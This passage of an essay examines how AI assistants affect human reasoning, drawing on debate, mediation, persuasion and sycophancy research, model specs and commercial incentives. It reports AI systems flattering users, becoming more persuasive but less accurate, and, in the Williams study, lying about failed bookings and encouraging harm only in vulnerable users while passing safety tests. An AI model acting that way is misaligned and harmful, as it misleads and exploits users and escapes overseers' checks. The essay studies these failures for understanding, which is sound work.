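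| | Right at the end, if right at the start | Right at the end, if wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the truth | 90% | 75% |
| Adviser argued for the falsehood | 49% | 19% |

Taking both kinds of starting opinion together, people ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases, then:

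percentage right = 37 + 47 × *a*

People's accuracy with an adviser exceeds the 70.1% achieved with debate once the adviser is right about 70% of the time. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, people would be right about 82% of the time, assuming they treated it the same way. Debate therefore helps protect users who can't tell whether an adviser is bad or dishonest, but they would be more accurate with a good adviser. Each session also took about 11 minutes.

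Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge debates. Models given the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the people were. Letting models judge as well as argue might therefore give a user more accurate verdicts, but she would not have weighed the arguments herself and would be no better prepared for the next objection.

### Drafting common ground

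Political disagreements often have no right answer, but people may still need to act together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator built by Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people could reach agreement through free discussion.

Each person in a group of about five privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the software combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose the top few. Members then rank those drafts themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and rank revised versions.

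In 75 groups, a member with some training and the promise of a bonus also wrote statements as a human mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. These mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the AI's statements to a professional's.

People's positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five groups. It didn't rise in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. But nobody in those groups talked to anyone, so the experiment can't show that AI mediation works better than an ordinary conversation.

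The mediator gave minority opinions a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, more than their 29% average share of divided groups. Even so, majorities grew more often than minorities did. An online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population produced similar results. Support there for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused such shifts, but the mediator can't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on a mistake.

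Critics object more to the Habermas Machine's goal than to its results. The developers trained it to write statements that people would endorse, and Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* complains that they then treated agreement as evidence of successful deliberation. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also points out that Habermas did not hold that deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement without sharing every view in it.

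In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes the related criticism that participants only write and rate opinions in private. Suppose a landlord on a panel writes that the rent cap would stop new building, and the revised statement says that some members are concerned about supply. The tenant has read the objection, but she hasn't had to answer it, and the landlord couldn't press her. Arguing with each other first and using the mediator afterwards would serve Mill's purpose better.

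The predicted rankings may also be less accurate for some people than for others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up about the Habermas Machine, warns that language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. These people might then never see drafts they would have liked. Others may not take part at all, since *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups are significantly less willing to accept AI mediation. For reasons like these, Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, want communities to treat AI-written summaries of public opinion as guidance and never as a binding decision.

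### How well chatbots persuade

Assistants can also argue for only one side. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds, while a control group chatted about something else. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

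Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covered three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. The successful methods worked largely by getting the model to supply more information, but they also made it less accurate.

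In the version published in *Science* in December 2025, the most persuasive combination of methods moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. In a follow-up a month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same month on chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around ten points. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more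 inaccurate claims.

People respond more to what looks like evidence than to flattery or emotional appeals. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody can check twenty claims about housing or immigration during a ten-minute conversation. A false statistic can therefore persuade as well as a true one until somebody looks it up.

Skilled human opponents may not provide much protection either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, at least in writing.

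Researchers paid people in these experiments to have conversations they might otherwise have ended, and mostly measured their opinions, not their actions. A chatbot can seem convincing without changing what people do. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than human advice, a large difference. Yet they gave the charity £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. Nobody had told ChatGPT to push for a particular amount, so this doesn't show that a chatbot trying to change someone's behaviour would fail.

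### Supporting debate or steering it

A chatbot that helps the tenant test her opinion and one that works for the landlords' association may use the same model and make many of the same points. Four questions help tell them apart.

The first question is what the system is meant to do. What developers rewarded during training is better evidence of this than their stated purpose, which they can describe however they like. Developers who rewarded a model for how far it moved people's opinions trained it to steer them. The Habermas Machine's developers rewarded endorsement, which favours agreement without favouring a particular policy. To follow Mill, developers could reward a model if, a week later, its users are better able to answer an objection they haven't heard before.

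Whether an assistant treats both sides equally is easier to test from outside the conversation, because a researcher can give the same assistant to a supporter and an opponent of the rent cap. A good devil's advocate will argue equally hard against both, so a single one-sided conversation doesn't prove that the assistant is biased. Even with equal effort, the arguments may be unequal if the model's training data contained better material for one side, or if the model makes more errors for one side, as the election chatbots did.

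Accuracy has to cover omissions as well as false statements, since the landlords' chatbot could mislead the tenant with true findings alone.

The final test is whether the user could have reached either conclusion. An assistant passes if it would have accepted a different conclusion had the evidence supported it, and if a user with a good reply can keep her opinion. Users don't have to split evenly, since a good maths tutor brings nearly everyone to the same answer. A chatbot instructed to win fails this test even if the user is free to leave, because no reply could make it concede.

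Costello's conspiracy experiment does badly on two of these questions. The researchers chose the outcome beforehand and instructed the AI to argue for it, so the conversations were a form of steering. They also weren't symmetrical, because no chatbot defended the theories. However, almost all of the AI's claims were true. The evidence on whether people could have reached another conclusion is mixed but fairly encouraging. Most participants still believed their theory to some extent afterwards. Belief did not fall among those who had named a conspiracy that really happened, so the AI's arguments seem to have worked only when the facts supported them.

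The AI in the conspiracy conversations also persuaded people in the narrow sense, by giving them reasons they could assess. The conversations are defensible on the same grounds as a geography teacher's effort to convince a pupil that the Earth is round, which few people would object to. She too has chosen the outcome, but she chose it because of the evidence, and her reasons would hold up under the pupil's questions.

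Assistants that present opposing arguments are defensible only when they are accurate, because the same method can spread falsehoods. In 2026 Costello, Pennycook, Rand and several colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. The accuracy requirement therefore did more to favour the truth than debating skill did. Users can't see whether anyone has given a chatbot that requirement.

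### False balance

Giving both sides equal space creates false balance when a question is already settled. Suppose a father asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and an assistant presents a debate with three paragraphs for each side. The case for a link might even cite a real paper without mentioning that the journal retracted it. The father will probably conclude that doctors are divided, because the equal space misrepresents the evidence whatever the individual sentences say.

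Rahman's debates show how this could happen, because one side was always defending a falsehood. Accuracy improved overall, but many people had started out wrong. Among people who were strongly confident at the start, debate changed 13.1% of right answers to wrong ones and 33.3% of wrong answers to right ones. At those rates, debate raises accuracy only if fewer than about 72% of people start out right. If 95 out of 100 were right, it would mislead about 12 of them and correct one or two of the other five, leaving about 84 right. People would probably hold on to a well-known fact more firmly than they did to the difficult claims in this experiment, but a balanced debate can still mislead more people and correct fewer when more of them start out right.

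Mill recognised that on some questions, such as those in mathematics, "all the argument is on one side". But he still wanted people to understand why they should reject a false opinion, and an assistant can explain this without presenting the question as a debate. It could first tell the father that large studies have found no link, then explain where the idea came from, why it seemed plausible and what was wrong with the original research. He would be better prepared to talk to a worried neighbour than if he had only heard the conclusion.

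Many questions are only partly settled, so one format won't suit every part of them. If studies of other cities consistently found that rent caps reduced new building, the assistant should tell the tenant so. Whether keeping people in their homes justifies losing some new flats depends on values, so there the assistant should give her the best case for each answer. Debating the whole question would overstate the doubt about the effect on building, while giving a single answer to all of it would hide a choice that is hers to make.

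Someone also has to decide which questions are settled, and they may get it wrong. An assistant can reduce the harm from such mistakes by explaining what the agreement is based on and who still disagrees, so that users can challenge the claim that a question is settled. Mill observed that people would have less reason to trust Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it. Physicists kept questioning it, and in the early twentieth century they found that it needed correcting.

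## Whose interests the assistant serves

Developers gain when people use their assistants, approve of them and pay for them. Assistants can encourage all three by helping people reason well, but also by telling them what they want to hear. For example, a father who suspects that the measles vaccine caused his son's autism may dislike an assistant's explanation of why it didn't. If he gives the reply a thumbs down, and the developer trains its next model on such ratings, that model may be a little less likely to give other parents the same explanation.

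### How approval trains flattery

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them more than it should. Developers can cause this by accident late in training, when they score the model's replies and train it to produce more of the kinds that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

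Suppose a woman asks whether she was right to walk out of her sister's birthday dinner. One possible reply tells her that she was, and another asks what her sister had said. The developer's main signal rates the first reply at 0.5 and the second at 0.7, but their chances of a thumbs up are 0.8 and 0.5. If a thumbs up has weight *w*, the scores are:

"You were right": 0.5 + 0.8 × *w*

"What had she said?": 0.7 + 0.5 × *w*

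The flattering reply wins if *w* is above about 0.67. Below that, the main signal keeps flattery in check.

OpenAI believes something similar happened in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Its early explanation was that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

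OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules already discouraged it. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to let such doubts block a release even when the test results look good. OpenAI didn't publish how much weight it gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

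Training an assistant on users' approval resembles ranking a feed by engagement, since both reward whatever is predicted to get a reaction. A platform can improve its feed by asking people what they want, because people who reply to an insult often don't want more insults. Asking again won't remove flattery from an assistant, because users already say roughly what they want when they give a thumbs up. Flattery gets high ratings because people sincerely like it.

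The business incentives differ too. A feed funded by adverts earns more when people scroll for longer, but a developer that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing power behind each extra message without earning more. It mainly needs subscribers to renew, so it has less reason to prolong conversations but still has a reason to please users.

### Learning which users to exploit

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so that update offers little evidence of what longer training on approval would do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small model that already behaved safely, had other language models play users and rate its replies, and repeatedly retrained it on the ratings.

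In one task, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking software failed. They couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It also learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence.

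At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations gullible or dependent, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, but a model that could identify the gullible or dependent users from hints about their character could please both groups.

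Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because the test questions didn't contain the hints that triggered the behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, except in the booking task, where the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which was harder to detect.

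Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, some of which they designed to reward harmful advice. Their experiments therefore show what this kind of training can do if such users exist, but not how common such users are. Companies also train on many signals besides approval. But a company that checks only average satisfaction could miss serious harm to a small minority, because the harmed users would be satisfied too.

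### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more often. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of them. They endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

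The study's main finding is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. It can't be a percentage increase for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position on only about 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements.

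Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either validated or criticised their behaviour. Those who got validation rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes taken from the Reddit forum, and the effects were larger. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read validation.

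People also rated the validating replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Many described the model as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect, much as warning labels failed in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

The study compared approval with disapproval, so the one-point gap combines any effects of the two. The researchers had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the experiment with real quarrels, nobody knew who was right, and some of the people who refused to apologise may have done nothing wrong. But a good adviser would still have asked about the other person, and the validating replies were significantly less likely to mention that person's point of view.

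### What the developers promise

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest edition on 29 October 2026. The edition has five underlying values, including human agency, and adds default behaviours meant to support it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

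An earlier edition of the Model Spec, published in October 2025, has a firm rule that the assistant must not pursue revenue for OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user who is short of money and needs only simple help asks about upgrading to a paid plan. The assistant should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a related commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which time is beneficial, and asking users may not settle the question, because a user whom the assistant has flattered would probably say the time was beneficial.

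A business that builds on OpenAI's model has more freedom to serve its own interests. The October 2025 edition lets a shop tell its assistant not to volunteer information about competitors and to steer customers towards the shop's products. This is no worse than what a shop employee does, as long as customers know whose assistant it is. A school can use the same authority to give pupils a maths tutor that offers only hints. The tutor should keep giving hints even if a pupil orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem.

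Anthropic's equivalent, a constitution for Claude published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement about what is good for the user. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should avoid encouraging dependence that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case relying on Claude is fine, but it may not be if she has said she wants to improve her programming. The test of what a user would endorse resembles Koralus's idea of a judgement that survives questioning, and has the same weakness, because long use of an assistant might change what the user would endorse.

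OpenAI and Anthropic want similar behaviour from their assistants on contested questions, though neither company treats every question as open. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an assistant that avoids steering users with an agenda and will explore any topic from any perspective. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on political controversies and usually keep its own opinions to itself, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

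OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over what a user can switch off. OpenAI makes truthfulness and objectivity defaults, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies when speaking for itself, though Claude can still write a one-sided essay on request. OpenAI's approach gives more weight to the user's present wishes and avoids having the company decide what is good for people. OpenAI gives the same reason for not training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. Anthropic's approach offers more protection to users who would regret their present wishes, but it depends on Claude recognising who those users are.

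### Checking conduct against the promises

The GPT-4o update broke a published rule, so researchers need to test what assistants do as well as read what their developers intend. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, tests six kinds of support for users' agency, including asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Support was low to moderate overall and varied a lot between developers. More capable models didn't consistently support users' agency more.

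Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values, a weakness that a single score would have hidden. This result may depend on what the researchers counted as manipulation, since urging someone to reconsider a selfish plan can look like either good advice or interference. Language models wrote the test questions and graded the answers, which made a large test affordable, but the scores may reflect the grading models' biases.

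OpenAI has released its own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, and reports that compliance has improved over time, though a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. These tests are useful for finding where models break the rules, but a company testing its own models has some reason to choose easy tests. Even an independent test might miss a model like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which treated almost everyone well. Testers would need to play many different users, including lonely and credulous ones, and compare the replies.

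### Adverts, subscriptions and agents that buy

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT with American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the adverts would be labelled, appear separately from the answers and not influence them. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would remain free of adverts. In December 2025 Meta had already started using people's conversations with its AI, in most countries, to help choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram.

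Keeping adverts out of the answers matters a great deal. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, nearly three times as many people chose a sponsored book when an assistant promoted such books in conversation as when they used a search engine. A labelled advert below an honest answer is much closer to the search engine. But separating adverts from answers doesn't remove every conflict of interest. A company that earns money from adverts gains when people have more conversations, particularly about things they might buy. It could encourage these conversations by making the assistant more useful, or by having it end each answer with a tempting question.

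Refusing adverts removes that motive but not the incentive to flatter, because people who feel validated may be more willing to renew a subscription. A developer without adverts can also train on users' ratings, and in Anthropic's study of Claude, users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others.

Personal agents such as Muse and Dots make commercial influence harder to see. Someone searching for a hotel can skip the results marked "Sponsored", but someone who tells an agent to book one may see only the hotel it picked. If the agent's developer receives a commission from some hotels, the user needs to know about the commission and what the agent would have picked without it.

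OpenAI requires an agent to agree with the user on the scope of a task, including what it may spend and when it must ask permission. In one of its examples, an assistant planning a business trip to London proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a hotel near Canary Wharf. These limits protect the user from an unexpected bill, but dozens of hotels might satisfy them, and they don't ensure that the agent chooses among those hotels in the user's interest. More requests for approval wouldn't necessarily help, since OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. It might be better for the agent to ask once, showing two or three alternatives and any payment its developer would get from each.

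### Privacy and ownership

Koralus wants to change who controls the assistant as well as how it behaves. He calls for strict privacy to protect freedom of thought, because a woman wondering whether to leave her husband may not type the question if a company can read it.

The main objection to keeping conversations private is that outsiders find many harms by looking at them. OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o partly by monitoring early use and feedback, and Anthropic could measure disempowerment only because it had real conversations to classify. If nobody could see conversations, an assistant could exploit its most vulnerable users for years without anyone noticing. Researchers could still test assistants with invented users, and real users could volunteer their conversations, but the people most attached to a flattering assistant might be the least likely to volunteer.

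The strongest models run on their developers' computers, so a user normally has to share her thoughts with the company. Koralus proposes storing the user's questions and settings separately from the model, and sending requests to it without having to trust anyone with their contents. He acknowledges that this would need new methods. Until they exist, many users will have to choose between running a weaker model at home and trusting a company with their data to use a stronger one.

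Koralus also wants users to own their assistants, so that no company or government can change the settings without permission, cut off the service or use it to put pressure on them. If users had owned GPT-4o, OpenAI could not have made it more flattering without their permission. But the mistake would also have been harder to undo. OpenAI replaced the model for everyone in about a day, whereas owners would each have had to accept the correction, and those who enjoyed the flattering version might have refused.

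Controlling an assistant's settings doesn't give a user control over its training. She can tell it to be critical, but if its developer has trained it to please people, it may have learned to offer mild criticisms that people enjoy. To change that, she would need to retrain the model or switch to another one.

### Interchangeable parts and competing assistants

Koralus would make switching easier by building assistants from interchangeable parts. A user could keep her stored questions, replace the model that processes them, and get a better set of questions about pensions from someone else. A tenants' union and a landlords' association could each publish questions about a rent cap, and a voter could load both.

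But parts that work well separately can work badly together. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial, and one company had designed and tested all of them. With parts from five suppliers, it might be hard to find which one caused the flattery, and each supplier could blame the others. Every connection between parts also gives an attacker another way in, which is a problem because Koralus wants users to be able to trust the assistant's output without second-guessing it. Someone would have to test the common combinations, and people with unusual ones would be taking a risk.

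Finally, Koralus wants a market in which assistants compete on effectiveness, ease of use and how well they suit the user's personality. Competition would limit the power of any one developer, and a company caught taking secret commissions could lose customers. But users may choose the assistant that flatters them. Koralus objected to personalised nudges by asking who would buy an assistant that gives unwelcome warnings, and the same objection could apply to an assistant that raises unwelcome questions.

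Some candid assistants could stay in business even if users preferred flattery. Suppose a flattering assistant loses 8% of its users each month, a candid one loses 10%, and everyone who leaves one joins the other. The flattering assistant will eventually have 10 ÷ (10 + 8), or about 56%, of the users. The greater danger is that the candid assistant's developer will notice that it loses users faster and copy the flattering one. Koralus concedes in a footnote that decentralised systems don't always reward the pursuit of truth.

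People sometimes pay for criticism. Novelists hire editors and runners hire coaches, usually because they can see the results. Programmers can likewise tell if an assistant praised code that doesn't work. Someone who asks about a quarrel with her sister may never learn that the advice was bad, particularly if she thinks the assistant is objective. Competition is therefore likely to work worst for personal advice.

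Published comparisons of how readily assistants flatter could help people choose one, as crash tests help car buyers. When people choose also matters. The woman might prefer an assistant that takes her side during a quarrel, but on a calm afternoon she might want one that would ask about her sister. An assistant could let her choose the questioning approach in advance and make her wait a day before changing the setting, although she could easily switch to a rival that let her change it immediately.
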